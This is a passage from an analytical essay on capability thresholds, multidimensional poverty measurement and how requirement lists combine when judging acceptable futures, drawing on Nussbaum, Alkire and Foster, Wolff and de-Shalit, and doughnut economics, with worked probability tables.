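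Nussbaum's list comes close to meeting the first two conditions. She regards each item as an entitlement, and because she asks about opportunities, she would not count the thin actor as falling short. The third condition is harder to meet because surveys mostly record functionings rather than opportunities. A researcher could therefore accept the conjunctive standard as an account of what people are owed and still use a second cutoff to estimate how many fall short of it.

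### Letting a future miss a threshold

Alkire and Foster designed their rule for people, and neither they nor Nussbaum apply it to whole futures. If someone did, allowing one or two failures could greatly increase the share of futures that pass. For example, with ten independent thresholds, each with a pass rate of 0.9, 35% of futures would clear all ten, 74% would clear at least nine, and 93% would clear at least eight.

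What happens as the list grows depends on whether the rule forgives a fixed number of failures or a fixed share.

| Thresholds | All cleared | At most two missed | At least 80% cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 93% | 93% |
| 20 | 12% | 68% | 96% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 11% | 99% |

If the rule allows two failures however long the list is, acceptable futures still become rare, but it takes a longer list. If it requires 80% of the thresholds, a longer list makes acceptable futures more common, because the average future meets 90% of its thresholds and fewer futures fall far enough below that average to miss 80%. If it requires 95%, a longer list makes acceptable futures rarer, with 39% of futures passing when there are 20 thresholds and 6% when there are 100. So the claim that each added requirement leaves fewer acceptable futures is true of conjunctive standards, but not of every standard that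 uses thresholds.

A correlation of 0.5 between the scores raises the share of futures that clear all ten thresholds, as in the previous section, but lowers the share that clear at least eight from 93% to 86%. Correlation concentrates the failures in fewer futures, so more futures have no failures, but more also have at least three, which is too many even under a rule that allows two.

A rule that requires nine thresholds out of ten ignores how bad a failure is. A future could keep a tenth of its people as slaves and still pass, if it missed only the threshold for bodily integrity. Such cases needn't be rare, since more than half of the futures that pass this rule in the independent example miss one threshold. Alkire and Foster's *Understandings and misunderstandings of multidimensional poverty measurement* (2011) describes poverty as the state of having multiple deprivations, so a person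 with one deprivation, however severe, would not count as poor unless that dimension had a large weight. That is a reasonable way to use the word "poverty", but it would be strange to call a future acceptable despite a severe failure just because it had only one.

Weighting the dimensions can fix this. If a dimension's weight is at least k, anyone deprived in it counts as poor. An essential threshold needs twice the weight of an ordinary one when the rule allows one ordinary failure, and three times the weight when it allows two. A future then passes if it clears every essential threshold and misses no more of the others than the rule allows. The next table gives the results for ten independent thresholds, each with a pass rate of 0.9.

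| Essential thresholds | One other miss allowed | Two other misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 93% |
| 1 | 70% | 85% |
| 3 | 62% | 71% |
| 5 | 54% | 59% |
| 10 | 35% | 35% |

Making one or three thresholds essential makes the rule only slightly harder to satisfy. But each essential item brings it closer to the conjunctive standard, and the two are identical once all ten are essential. Nussbaum would make all ten essential for the purposes of justice. Someone judging how good a future is could be more selective, and might treat freedom from slavery as essential but not play. Arneson's objection that a life can go very well while missing something on the list is a reason to be selective, but the arguments from survey errors and limited budgets are not.

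The weights have to add up to 1, so making one dimension decisive can reduce the influence of the others. In the four-person example, suppose schooling gets a weight of 1/2 and the other three dimensions get 1/6 each, with k still at 0.5. Person 4 now counts as poor because she lacks schooling. But person 2, who lacks income and sanitation, no longer counts as poor because her score is now 1/3. To count her as poor, k would have to fall to 1/3.

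### The dispute over weights

Choosing weights means deciding how one deprivation compares with another. Soon after the global index appeared in 2010, Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's research director, asked in Oxfam's *Guest Blog* how anyone could treat the death of a child as equivalent to having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and owning almost no household goods. The weights do make these equivalent, since a child's death counts for 1/6 and each of the other three deprivations counts for 1/18.

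Alkire replied in a second post, Oxfam's *The co-creator of the UN’s new Multidimensional Poverty Index*, that the index adds up deprivations, not levels of achievement, and so needs weaker assumptions about measurement. She also defended setting the weights openly as value judgements, and noted that the prices economists use to measure income poverty have problems too. Her first point is correct but doesn't answer Ravallion, because he also compares deprivations. Her defence of open weights is stronger, since any rule between union and intersection has to specify which combinations count, and people can at least object to weights that are published.

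The union rule needs no explicit weights, but it still depends on a value judgement. If having no bank account and having a child out of school are both on the list, either one is enough for a household to count as falling short. As Alkire and Robles argue, that judgement is made in choosing the indicators.

The choice of weights matters less if the results hardly depend on it. Alkire reports a check that gave health, education and living standards in turn a weight of one half, with a quarter for each of the other two. Under all the weightings, 88% of pairs of countries kept the same order. Sen's intersection approach would rank those pairs and leave the other 12% undecided. That is reassuring about the ranking of countries, but it doesn't show that the same households count as poor under each set of weights.

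Sam Jones (2019), in *Counting-based multidimensional poverty identification*, shows that the weights in a counting rule can be a misleading guide to whom the rule identifies as poor. One of his examples compares two weighting schemes for five dimensions. The first gives dimension 1 more than three times the weight of dimension 5 (0.328 against 0.099), while the second gives it less weight than dimension 5 (0.136 against 0.194). With suitable cutoffs, both schemes count exactly the same people as poor, whatever their deprivations. When he applied them to survey data from Mozambique, both gave a poverty rate of 49%. Whether dimension 1 gets a weight of 0.328 or 0.136 could therefore make no difference to the headcount.

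Jones proposes describing a rule by its *minimal deprivation bundles* instead. These are the smallest combinations that make someone poor, so that removing any one deprivation from the bundle would take her out of poverty. For the global index, with k at one third, they are

- any two of the four health and education deprivations;
- any one of those four together with any three of the six living-standard deprivations;
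- all six living-standard deprivations.

That makes 6 + 80 + 1 = 87 bundles. The list makes Ravallion's complaint easier to assess, because people with no opinion about whether a weight should be 1/6 may well have one about which households should count as poor. For example, a household that has lost a child counts as poor if someone in it is also undernourished, but not if it has no other deprivation.

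Bundles can also express rules that weights can't. Permanyer, in *On the measurement of multidimensional poverty in multiple domain contexts*, criticises simple counting as too crude because it ignores how deprivations in the same area of life, such as health, relate to one another. Suppose two health indicators have weights a and b, two education indicators have weights c and d, and we want to count someone as poor if she has both health deprivations or both education deprivations, but not if she has just one of each. If k is the poverty cutoff, then a + b ≥ k and c + d ≥ k, so the four weights add up to at least 2k. But a + c < k and b + d < k, so they must also add up to less than 2k, which no set of weights can do.

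The same approach would work for futures. Instead of weighting ten capabilities, someone could list the combinations, or bundles, of failures that make a future unacceptable. Slavery might be a bundle by itself, while a lack of play might count only in combination with other failures. In these terms, Nussbaum's conjunctive standard is ten bundles of one item each. The effect of a longer list depends on the size of the bundles it adds. If failures are independent and each new threshold has a pass rate of 0.9, a new one-item bundle rules out a tenth of the futures that were acceptable before. A bundle of three new thresholds rules out only one in a thousand, because a future must miss all three to be excluded by it.

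## Why shortfalls cluster, and when thresholds pull against each other

In the surveys of 101 developing countries, about six times as many people cleared every threshold as we would expect if shortfalls were independent. The surveys don't show why shortfalls overlap so much, but the reason affects how to raise the joint pass rate. Fixing one shortfall will help with several at once if it causes the others, but may leave the rest as they were if poverty causes them all. Some thresholds may also become harder to meet as a society meets others.

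### Clustering, and the functionings that spread

In *Disadvantage*, Wolff and de-Shalit (2007) note that most people agree governments should help the worst off first, but disagree about who that is because they weigh health, friendship and safety differently. Wolff and de-Shalit suggest ranking social groups under many sets of weights and looking for groups that come near the bottom under almost all of them. For example, under nearly any weights, a city trader who does well at everything except play is better off than an unemployed person with poor health, insecure housing and few friends. Sen's intersection approach is similar but requires every set of weights to agree.

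Wolff and de-Shalit use the term "clustering of disadvantage" for cases where the same people do badly at most things. In such cases, the exact weights matter little. Disadvantages can build up over time, as when someone loses a job, then a home, then friends and finally their health. They can also pass from parents to children.

Wolff and de-Shalit consulted nearly 100 adults in Israel and Britain between 2004 and 2006 to find out which functionings people think most important. Some were unemployed, homeless or ill, and others worked with such people. In the main interviews, each person saw a card with Nussbaum's ten headings and four additions, such as being able to live within the law, and chose the three that mattered most. Six of Nussbaum's headings ranked highest: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation, control over one's environment, and senses, imagination and thought.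 The sample wasn't meant to represent the public. About forty participants were social work students who wrote their answers after a ninety-minute discussion of the research, which could have steered them towards its categories.

A functioning can be important without having much influence on others. A *fertile functioning* helps to secure other functionings, and a *corrosive disadvantage* tends to cause other disadvantages. The interviewees thought affiliation was among the most fertile functionings. For instance, a volunteer who worked with disabled people said that those without friends had nobody to help them when they met a physical obstacle.

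The opposite of a corrosive disadvantage isn't always a fertile functioning. Constant fear of assault can damage most of a person's life, but physical safety may bring few further advantages. Wolff and de-Shalit also point out that removing a cause doesn't always undo its effects, just as reversing a steamroller doesn't help the person it has run over.

Nussbaum adopts both ideas in *Creating Capabilities*. She treats Vasanti's loan as fertile and the violence of Vasanti's husband as corrosive, and she thinks governments should look for such cases when deciding where to act first. But she complains that Wolff and de-Shalit don't make clear whether the functioning or the capability produces the benefit. For example, if the opportunity to make friends were enough, a town could open a community centre and leave the rest to its residents, but if the benefit comes from having friends, people who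 never visit the centre gain nothing.

Wolff had already defended the emphasis on functionings in Berges's *Interview with Jonathan Wolff* (2006). He argued that capabilities are difficult to measure and that taking up an "opportunity" can require anything from raising a hand to changing one's diet, job and social life. *On Fertile Functionings* (2013), de-Shalit and Wolff's reply to Nussbaum, describes a fertile functioning as an achievement in one area that is likely to bring benefits elsewhere, and so attributes those benefits to the functioning itself. They are also more cautious about affiliation than in the book, where they had claimed strong evidence that it was very fertile. In the reply, they say only that they "speculated" that it would be.

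### Three reasons for overlap

Two shortfalls can occur together because something else causes both, because one causes the other, or because their definitions overlap. Wolff and de-Shalit give examples of all three, though they don't sort them this way.

According to the political theorist Brian Barry, Americans with drug convictions could lose their welfare benefits, job prospects and vote. Because the conviction caused all three losses, finding such a person a job wouldn't have restored their vote. Hunger, by contrast, can directly cause another shortfall. When more Israeli children went hungry in the late 1990s, their teachers reported that they couldn't concentrate and were falling behind.

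Shortfalls can also cluster because definitions overlap, which is easier to miss. One interviewee, who had worked with teenagers in trouble, proposed judging their autonomy and affiliation partly by their bodily health. Anyone who followed his advice would tend to judge that unhealthy teenagers lacked autonomy, even if neither problem affected the other.

Researchers can detect this overlap by checking whether two measures use the same information. Separating the other two explanations is harder, because a survey taken at one time can't show which shortfall came first. Following people over time can show the order, but a hidden common cause could still produce one shortfall before the other. The best evidence comes from changing one capability and seeing whether the others change too.

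Wolff and de-Shalit report an Israeli study that followed people who were 70 years old in 1990. By 2002, 61% of those who had said they were lonely had died, compared with 29% of the others. The loneliness came before the deaths, but the raw percentages don't rule out the possibility that people who were already ill in 1990 were lonely because they couldn't go out. Wolff and de-Shalit also cite the social policy researcher Tania Burchardt, who followed a cohort for several years and found that being poor, out of work or poorly qualified was associated with a higher risk of developing a disability. So disabled people's difficulty in earning a living doesn't fully explain the link between poverty and disability.

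Susan Mayer's work on American families suggests that more money might do less for poor children than the correlations imply. She calculated that doubling the average income of the poorest fifth of families from $10,000 to $20,000 a year, in 1992 dollars, would cut the overall high school dropout rate from 17.3% to 16.1% and raise average schooling from 12.80 to 12.83 years. Wolff and de-Shalit call this unpromising, but the figures cover all children. If the whole change came from the poorest fifth, their dropout rate would fall by about 6 points, a worthwhile gain, though their schooling would increase by only about two months. Mayer concludes that once children have the basics, their parents' characteristics matter more than anything extra money can buy, which would make those characteristics a common cause of low income and poor schooling. Her estimates depend on her assumptions and,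 like the loneliness figures, are decades old.

A functioning can be fertile for one person without being fertile for everyone at once. In Israel in 2002, unemployment was 14.3% among people with no more than four years of education and 4.5% among those with at least sixteen. Sending everyone to university wouldn't bring unemployment down to 4.5%, because graduates get jobs partly by being better qualified than other applicants. Some of the benefit would remain, because education also teaches useful skills. Setting a standard for everyone therefore requires evidence about what happens when everyone gains a functioning, because comparisons between individuals can exaggerate that effect.

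Recent poverty data suggest that no single common cause explains all the overlap. *Multidimensional Poverty in Least Developed Countries* (Alkire and Selden, 2026) compares two districts of Lesotho with almost the same score on the global poverty index, 0.120 and 0.124. Undernutrition contributes far more to poverty in Butha-Buthe, and lack of schooling contributes far more in Mohale's Hoek. If general poverty were the whole explanation, the two districts should have similar mixes of deprivations.

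Two hardships can also overlap heavily without clustering. OPHI and UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Index 2025* (2025) reports that nearly 80% of the world's 1.1 billion multidimensionally poor people live with at least one climate hazard, such as extreme heat or flooding. In South Asia the figure is 99.1%. These people face several hardships together, but the percentages alone don't show that poor people are more likely to be exposed than others. If the same share of South Asians who aren't poor were exposed, poverty and exposure would be unrelated within the region.

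### What clustering does to the joint pass rate

The cause of the overlap matters. For example, if 80% of people clear the threshold for each of affiliation, health and education, and the three are independent, then 51.2% (0.8³) clear all three.

Now suppose that people who clear the threshold for affiliation have a 90% chance of clearing the one for health and the same chance for education, while people who miss it have only a 40% chance of clearing each. Within each group, health and education are independent. The pass rates for health and education are both still 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%, but 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 64.8% of people now clear all three thresholds.

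A programme then brings half of the people who lack affiliation up to the threshold, which raises the pass rate for affiliation to 90%. The second-to-last column of the table gives the result if affiliation is fertile, so that these people's chances of passing in health and education rise to 90%. The last column gives the result if a common cause produced the clustering, so that their health and education stay the same.

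| Shortfalls | Independent | Clustered | After the programme, if affiliation is fertile | After the programme, if there is a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 64.8% | 72.9% | 66.4% |
| One | 38.4% | 17.6% | 17.8% | 20.8% |
| Two | 9.6% | 10.4% | 5.7% | 9.2% |
| Three | 0.8% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

For the same total number of shortfalls, clustering raises the share of people with none but makes life worse for the rest. Those with any shortfall have 1.7 on average instead of 1.2, and nine times as many people have all three.

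If affiliation is fertile, the programme raises the joint pass rate by 8.1 points, because the pass rates for health and education also rise, from 80% to 85%. If the shortfalls instead have a common cause, the joint rate rises by only 1.6 points, since most of the people who gain affiliation still fall short in something else. The increase would be 6.4 points if the three capabilities were independent. A survey taken before the programme would look the same whether or not affiliation was fertile.

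This creates a difficulty for Wolff and de-Shalit's main policy proposal, which is to "decluster" disadvantage until nobody can say which group is worst off. A government that did this without changing the pass rate for each threshold would move the society from the second column of figures to the first. Far fewer people would have all three shortfalls, which is an improvement, but the share who clear every threshold would fall from 65% to 51%. That would be a step backwards under a conjunctive standard that counted only the people who pass.

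Wolff and de-Shalit recommend preventing corrosive disadvantages and building up fertile functionings. In the example, doing so raises the share of people with no shortfalls and halves the share with all three. They say absolute levels of disadvantage matter as well as clustering, so they wouldn't want governments to decluster by spreading the same amount of disadvantage more evenly.

### When meeting one threshold makes another harder

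People who are short of money often protect one functioning by risking another. Honey collectors in the Sundarbans, the mangrove forests of the Bengal delta, enter tiger territory to feed their families, and Wolff and de-Shalit report that tigers kill about fifty of them a year. In a less dramatic case, 42% of Jewish Israelis and 64% of Arab Israelis said they had neglected their teeth to look after the rest of their health.

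Governments can also create such conflicts. In the 1960s and 1970s, British authorities cleared slums and moved the residents into tower blocks with better heating, kitchens and sanitation. In his interview with Berges, Wolff says the new homes were mostly an improvement, but the move broke up communities and led to loneliness, ill health and addiction. He blames "tunnel vision" for many such conflicts and thinks a different policy could often have avoided them.

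In the extreme case, where no one fell short on more than one capability, only 40% of people in the three-capability example would clear every threshold, compared with 51% if shortfalls were independent.

Higher incomes could free the honey collectors from their choice, but the conflict between meeting social standards and limiting environmental damage has so far grown with income. Researchers study this conflict with the "doughnut", a diagram devised by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring is a set of minimum social standards, such as enough food and a say in politics. Its outer ring is a set of limits on damage to the Earth, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. These limits apply to humanity's total impact, not to what each person can do, so they aren't capabilities. But exceeding them could make it harder for later generations to reach the social standards.

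A 2018 study found no country that met its residents' basic needs at a globally sustainable level of resource use, according to *Charting the social shortfall and ecological overshoot of nations* (Fanning, O'Neill and colleagues). *The social shortfall and ecological overshoot of nations* (Fanning, O'Neill and Hickel, 2022) extended the work to 11 social and 6 ecological indicators, covering more than 140 countries from 1992 to 2015. Countries tended to cross the ecological limits faster than they reached the social thresholds. The share of countries exceeding a limit rose from 32–55%, depending on the limit, to 50–66%.

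The fact that no country succeeds is weaker evidence of a conflict than it seems. Suppose 42% of countries stay within each of the six limits, which is the middle of the range for 2015. If the limits were independent, about 0.5% of countries (0.42⁶) would stay within all six. That is less than one country in 140, even before we apply any social thresholds.

Comparing rich and poor countries provides better evidence. *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance* (Fanning and Raworth, 2025) divides countries into three groups by income per person and compares them on 21 social indicators and six ecological footprints, using 2017 figures. The footprints include the impact of imported goods.

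| | Poorest 40% of countries | Middle 40% | Richest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of people below a social standard | 60% | 29% | 6.6% |
| Ecological limits exceeded, out of six | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Median amount by which footprints exceed the limits | 1% | 96% | 273% |

The richer groups do better on the social standards and worse on the ecological limits. We would have no reason to expect this pattern if results on the two were independent.

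Meeting people's needs may not require so much damage. Income could cause both, since it pays for hospitals and also for flights and large cars. If so, a country might cut its footprint a good deal without closing any hospitals. Fanning and Raworth acknowledge that their framework has no directly traceable link between the social and ecological sides, so it can't show how much of the damage comes from meeting the minimum standards. They argue that countries should stop depending on economic growth, but their data show only that growth so far hasn't met both sets of requirements, not that any particular alternative would.

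### From households and countries to futures

Wolff and de-Shalit study people, and Fanning and Raworth study countries and the world as it is now. Predicting how thresholds would combine across possible futures requires a further inference from their findings, and the two kinds of evidence support different predictions.

Countries that do well on one social standard mostly do well on the others. The poorest group of countries does worst on 19 of the 21 indicators, all except corruption and homicide. If futures vary as countries do, the share that meets every social threshold would be well above what we would expect if the thresholds were independent, and adding ecological limits would lower it.

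Even the social shortfalls don't always shrink together over time. Between 2000 and 2022, the share of the world's population without internet access fell from 93% to 37%, and the share living in countries without good coverage of essential health services fell from 79% to 28%, while the share living under autocratic governments rose from 46% to 71%. But this is only one 22-year history, so it can't show how often these shortfalls would have diverged if history had gone differently.

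Household surveys have much larger samples, but they can't settle the question because they compare people who share the same climate, technology and international order, all of which could differ between futures. They also miss conflicts that appear only when everyone is counted together. A family can have good food, healthcare and schooling in a society that exceeds five of the six ecological limits, and a household survey would record that family as meeting every threshold.

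Some conflicts also disappear when the available options change. Kerala's school meals removed one for families who had to choose between food and education, and cheap clean energy might remove part of the conflict between income and the climate. Even a perfectly measured correlation under today's technology could therefore be a poor guide to a future with different technology.

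## Whether lenient thresholds can offset a longer list

Whoever draws up a list can choose how high to set the thresholds, though nobody knows how strongly meeting one correlates with meeting the others across possible futures. Lower thresholds could keep acceptable futures common as the list grows, but while the necessary reduction is easy to calculate, it is harder to justify.

### How far the thresholds have to fall

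Suppose we want a share q of futures to clear all n thresholds, which are independent and equally hard to meet. Each threshold needs a pass rate p such that pⁿ = q, so

p = q^(1/n).

Suppose the n thresholds on a list are independent and equally strict, and a share q of futures must meet them all. Each threshold can then exclude a share 1 − q^(1/n) of futures. On a long list this is close to ln(1/q)/n, so doubling the number of thresholds roughly halves the share that each can exclude. For half of all futures to be acceptable, each threshold can exclude 6.7% of them on a list of ten, but only 3.4% on a list of twenty.

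How much lower the thresholds must be depends on how achievements vary between futures. The table gives the thresholds that keep half of all futures acceptable. In the third column, achievements are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the last two columns, they follow a bell curve, and the thresholds are in standard deviations below the mean.

| Thresholds | Pass rate each needs if independent | Even scale, independent | Bell curve, independent | Bell curve, correlation of 0.5 |
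|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 0.13 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 93% | 0.067 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.034 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.014 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Suppose the even scale measures the schooling that a future provides, from 0 to 20 years. With five thresholds on the list, the one for schooling could be 2.6 years. With fifty, it would have to be about three months, which is hardly a requirement. If schooling instead follows a bell curve with a mean of 12 years and a standard deviation of 2, going from five thresholds to fifty lowers the one for schooling only from 9.7 years to 7.6, because few futures lie far below the mean. With a standard deviation of 4, it falls from 7.5 years to 3.2.

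Lowering a threshold can't make a future acceptable if it provides none of the capability. If 5% of futures give people no say in politics, any political threshold above zero excludes them. If each item on the list were completely missing from 5% of futures, independently of the others, a list of 14 or more would make most futures unacceptable, however low the thresholds were. Nobody knows which of these patterns best describes any of the ten capabilities, so we can't say how much leniency a longer list would require.

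### Who sets the levels

Nussbaum leaves it to constitution-makers, courts and legislators to set each threshold, and wants them to choose a level that is "aspirational but not utopian". A threshold that no nation could meet would create tragic choices everywhere that even ingenuity and effort wouldn't resolve, while one that every nation could meet easily would probably demand less than human dignity requires.

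In *Aspiration and the Capabilities List* (2015), Nussbaum tends to favor high thresholds. She says that no nation fully meets the demands of her list, though she thinks nations could. People don't know what they can achieve until they try, and without a bold goal they may stop trying. She doubts, for example, that anyone in 1970 would have guessed that same-sex marriage would be legal in the United States by 2015.

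Her example of a well-chosen level is schooling in India, which became an enforceable constitutional right in 2010 although many schools were in a miserable state. Some states, particularly Kerala and Tamil Nadu, had come close to full enrolment in elementary school, which showed that the goal was achievable. The Supreme Court's 2001 order on midday meals sets guidelines for calories and grams of protein, which change from time to time to reflect medical knowledge and what is currently possible. A court can therefore set a numerical threshold for an abstract capability, though the number measures the food served and not the capability to be well nourished.

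None of this gives a nation a reason to lower one threshold because it has added another. If legislators reduced the standard of healthcare because they had added play to the list, they would owe sick people less for a reason that has nothing to do with sickness. Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, criticises a similar mistake. Researchers in Britain often used the level of state benefits as the poverty line, so a government could reduce the number of people counted as poor by cutting benefits. Sen replies that "inescapable poverty is still poverty". Choosing thresholds to reach a target pass rate would be open to the same criticism.

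Nussbaum lets feasibility influence the thresholds somewhat, since she thinks well-chosen thresholds will usually be compatible. If a new item competes with the others for the same money or time, that could justify somewhat lower thresholds, but a fall in the joint pass rate alone would not.

Some thresholds can't be lowered, because Nussbaum requires equality in voting and religious freedom. She has become stricter about speech too. She used to think that Germany's history justified its ban on antisemitic publications, and that nations could set different thresholds for free speech. After campaigns in India against books about Hinduism, she concluded that governments would abuse such exceptions. She now defends a high threshold for speech, religion and association that hardly varies between countries.

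These fixed thresholds limit how much lowering the others can help. Suppose that three of ten independent thresholds are fixed and that 80% of futures clear each of the three. Only 51% of futures then clear all three, so for half of all futures to be acceptable, each of the other seven thresholds needs a pass rate of 99.7%. If four thresholds are fixed at the same 80% pass rate, at most 41% of futures can be acceptable, even if every future clears the other six.

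### Whether any cutoff is arbitrary

A common objection to thresholds is that their exact position is arbitrary, because health and education vary continuously and it is hard to find a point where someone just below has a claim of justice and someone just above has none. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, replies that some thresholds have an obvious position. If justice requires only that people be well nourished, the threshold is the point at which they are. In other cases, nobody needs to know the exact position. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, many people had so little food, shelter and medical care that they were below any reasonable threshold.

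These replies are convincing for one person and one capability, but requiring every capability makes small differences in the thresholds matter more. Suppose reasonable people disagree about whether to set thresholds at 1.3 or 1.5 standard deviations below the mean of a bell curve. Choosing the lower threshold raises the pass rate from 90% to 93% for a single capability, but from 36% to 50% for ten independent capabilities.

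Timmer also allows for a zone in which it is unclear whether someone has enough. A theory then needs a further rule for people in the zone, such as treating them as if they were below it. Timmer doesn't apply this idea to futures, but suppose that, for each of ten independent capabilities, 97% of futures are above the bottom of the zone and 85% are above the top. Then 20% of futures are clearly acceptable, 26% are clearly unacceptable because they are below at least one zone, and it is unclear whether the other 54% are acceptable. With twenty capabilities, only 4% are clearly acceptable. Zones avoid false precision, but a longer list still makes clearly acceptable futures rarer.

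A different response is to give the threshold less weight. In one of Timmer's examples, the threshold is 10 and two people could have 9 and 8, 10 and 7, or 10 and 1. Someone who gives limited extra value to reaching the threshold can prefer 10 and 7 to 9 and 8, but still prefer 9 and 8 to 10 and 1. A small error in placing the threshold then has a limited effect. A conjunctive standard can't use this response because it counts a narrow miss as a failure.

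### Low thresholds and two-level standards

Sufficientarians think that justice is about everyone having enough. According to Benbaji's *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, they hold that helping people is especially important only when they are badly off, and that most comparisons between people don't matter morally. *Capabilitarian Sufficiency* (Nielsen and Axelsen 2017) describes a dilemma that Paula Casal raised for this view. If the threshold is as high as contentment, it is hard to see why helping everyone below it is so urgent. But if it is as low as basic needs, the gap between the super-rich and people with barely enough still seems to matter.

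Nussbaum avoids the second half of the dilemma because she takes no position on inequality above the minimum. But a low threshold is still a problem for her, because a society could meet it while its people lacked things that dignity requires. For example, Nielsen and Axelsen say that people with an average lifespan of 55 years clearly don't have enough, whatever their relations with others are like.

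One solution is to set more than one threshold on the same scale. Timmer lists Benbaji and Robert Huseby among the philosophers who do this, whereas Nussbaum has one threshold for each capability. The lower threshold can mark the most urgent needs and the upper one a decent life. Nielsen (2025) holds that justice is fulfilled only if nobody is below the threshold in any of the eight areas of capability he proposes. Among shortfalls, he gives absolute priority to unmet basic needs.

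Suppose a standard sets two thresholds for each of ten independent capabilities, a lenient lower one that 99% of futures meet and a more demanding upper one that 80% meet. About 90% of futures meet all the lower thresholds, but only 11% meet all the upper ones. With twenty capabilities, the figures are 82% and 1%. Whether acceptable futures are rare therefore depends on which set of thresholds a future must meet to count as acceptable, which can't be determined from the pass rates alone.

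### Thresholds that rise with prosperity

A lenient threshold may not stay lenient. Sen describes surveys in York in which the share of working-class people below an unchanged poverty line fell from 31% in 1936 to less than 3% in 1951. The Labour Party had already claimed in its 1950 manifesto that "destitution has been banished". The sociologist Peter Townsend then used a higher line and found that about one in seven people in Britain was poor in 1960.

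Sen thinks the old line was too low, but he argues that poverty is still absolute in terms of capabilities, though often relative in terms of goods. He rejects the view that poverty is just a matter of having less than others, because a famine that made everyone poorer in the same proportion would then not increase poverty. In Adam Smith's example, a labourer in eighteenth-century Europe needed a linen shirt to appear in public without shame, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. The capability is the same in both cases, but it requires more goods in a richer society. If most families own cars, bus services may also get worse, and a family without a car may be less able to travel than it would be in a poorer country.

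The World Bank's poverty line is a recent case of a rising threshold, though it doesn't clearly support Sen. The Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) raised the line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3.00 a day. Together with new price and survey data, this increased the estimated number of extremely poor people in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) calculates that if the line had risen only with inflation, the count for 2024 would have been about 540 million rather than 817 million. The higher line therefore reclassified more than 250 million people as extremely poor.

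The line rose because the World Bank bases it on the median national poverty line among low-income countries, and several of those countries had raised theirs. The Bank attributes the increase to new price data and better surveys, not to higher expectations. It mentions rising standards only for its separate middle-income lines.

Comparing countries gives better evidence that standards rise with wealth. In the same international dollars, the national poverty line is $1.48 a day in the Democratic Republic of Congo and $43.16 in Norway. About 90% of the world's people are above the $3 line, but 20% are above a line of $30, which is close to Britain's. So the pass rate for income today could be 90% or 20%, depending on which countries' standard we use.

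Economic growth can still outpace a rising threshold, at least for some people. A post on the World Bank's blog *Let's Talk Development* argues that the cost of social inclusion shouldn't simply be a fixed proportion of average income, because even in a very poor society the linen shirt costs something. We can express this idea by supposing that a person needs an income of

a + b × m,

where m is average income and a and b are constants. Someone whose income is a fraction f of the average has enough if f × m ≥ a + b × m. If f is greater than b, this happens once average income reaches a/(f − b). If f is less than or equal to b, it never happens.

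For example, let a be 5 and b be 0.4, so that the threshold is 5 plus 40% of average income. A person with half the average income has enough once the average reaches 50. A person with 30% of the average never has enough, however rich the society becomes, unless her income rises relative to the average. Growth alone therefore can't guarantee that everyone will clear a threshold for taking part in society.

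### What greater wealth would lift

Much greater wealth, from advanced AI or any other source, would help with some capabilities more than others. Nielsen and Axelsen sort capabilities by how much they depend on a person's position relative to other people.

| Kind of capability | Examples | What having enough requires |
|---|---|---|
| Non-positional | Health, nutrition, housing | A decent level for everyone |
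| Quasi-positional | Education, affiliation | A decent level, though other people's levels affect what a person can do with it |
| Positional | Voting, social status, freedom from discrimination | More or less equal levels |

Wealth is most likely to raise pass rates for non-positional capabilities, which include much of what Nussbaum lists under life and bodily health. But even for these, wealth has limits. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2024) assumes that a society could give every healthy person a sufficient income, but couldn't remove every threat to health and safety even if it spent everything it had. The essay gives no empirical evidence for this, but it seems right as long as some diseases have no cure.

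With quasi-positional capabilities, wealth can pay for schools, but it can't give every graduate an advantage over other applicants. Wealth may also raise the amount of education people need. Nussbaum notes that the elementary schooling Adam Smith admired in Scotland would now leave someone unable to get most jobs.

Positional capabilities depend mainly on law and social attitudes. A country's wealth doesn't determine whether it gives everyone an equal vote. Between 2000 and 2022, autocratic government spread even as internet access and health services improved. Mark Peacock argues that Sen's approach allows for an "affluent poor", people with money who still fall short in a capability such as appearing in public without shame. A wealthy member of a despised minority might be an example.

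Other items on Nussbaum's list also depend on things that money doesn't reliably provide. Bodily integrity includes safety from domestic violence, which can also happen in rich households. Play requires free time, but Nussbaum notes that Americans work longer hours than people in most other wealthy countries. Greater wealth makes more leisure affordable, but employers and governments still influence whether people can take it.

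The kinds of capability also affect one another. Nielsen and Axelsen cite the epidemiologist Michael Marmot's finding that people with lower social status and less autonomy are more likely to develop heart disease and other illnesses. Marmot gives the example of a subway ride from central Washington to suburban Maryland, where life expectancy rises by about a year and a half with each mile. These figures alone don't show that status is the cause, since people along the route also differ in income and medical care. But if status does affect health, then in a richer society with wider gaps in status, health could improve less than the society's wealth would suggest.

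Suppose that ten independent thresholds each have a pass rate of 90%, and that wealth raises five of them to 99.9%. The joint pass rate increases from 35% to 59%. No amount of additional wealth could raise it noticeably further, because only 59% of futures clear the other five thresholds. Raising the pass rates of those five would require better laws, institutions and relationships, or lower thresholds.

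Lowering thresholds makes more futures acceptable but doesn't make near-best futures more common. In the earlier model with five independent factors, lowering every threshold from 0.5 to 0.13 increases the share of futures that are acceptable from 3% to 50%. Among the acceptable futures, the proportion whose factors multiply to more than 0.5 falls from about one in 40 to about one in 660.

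## Indivisible human rights and their gradual realization

A long list of requirements can also be made manageable without lowering the thresholds, by allowing time to meet them. Under international human rights treaties, governments commit to demanding goals but have time to reach some of them. The treaties' list is longer than Nussbaum's, and governments aren't supposed to pick the items they like. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum describes her own theory as a kind of human rights approach, since every person can claim each central capability from their government. She thinks the idea of capability also clarifies what it takes to secure a right, because people don't fully have a right until they are able to use it. Governments, courts and UN committees therefore have decades of experience with a standard much like hers.

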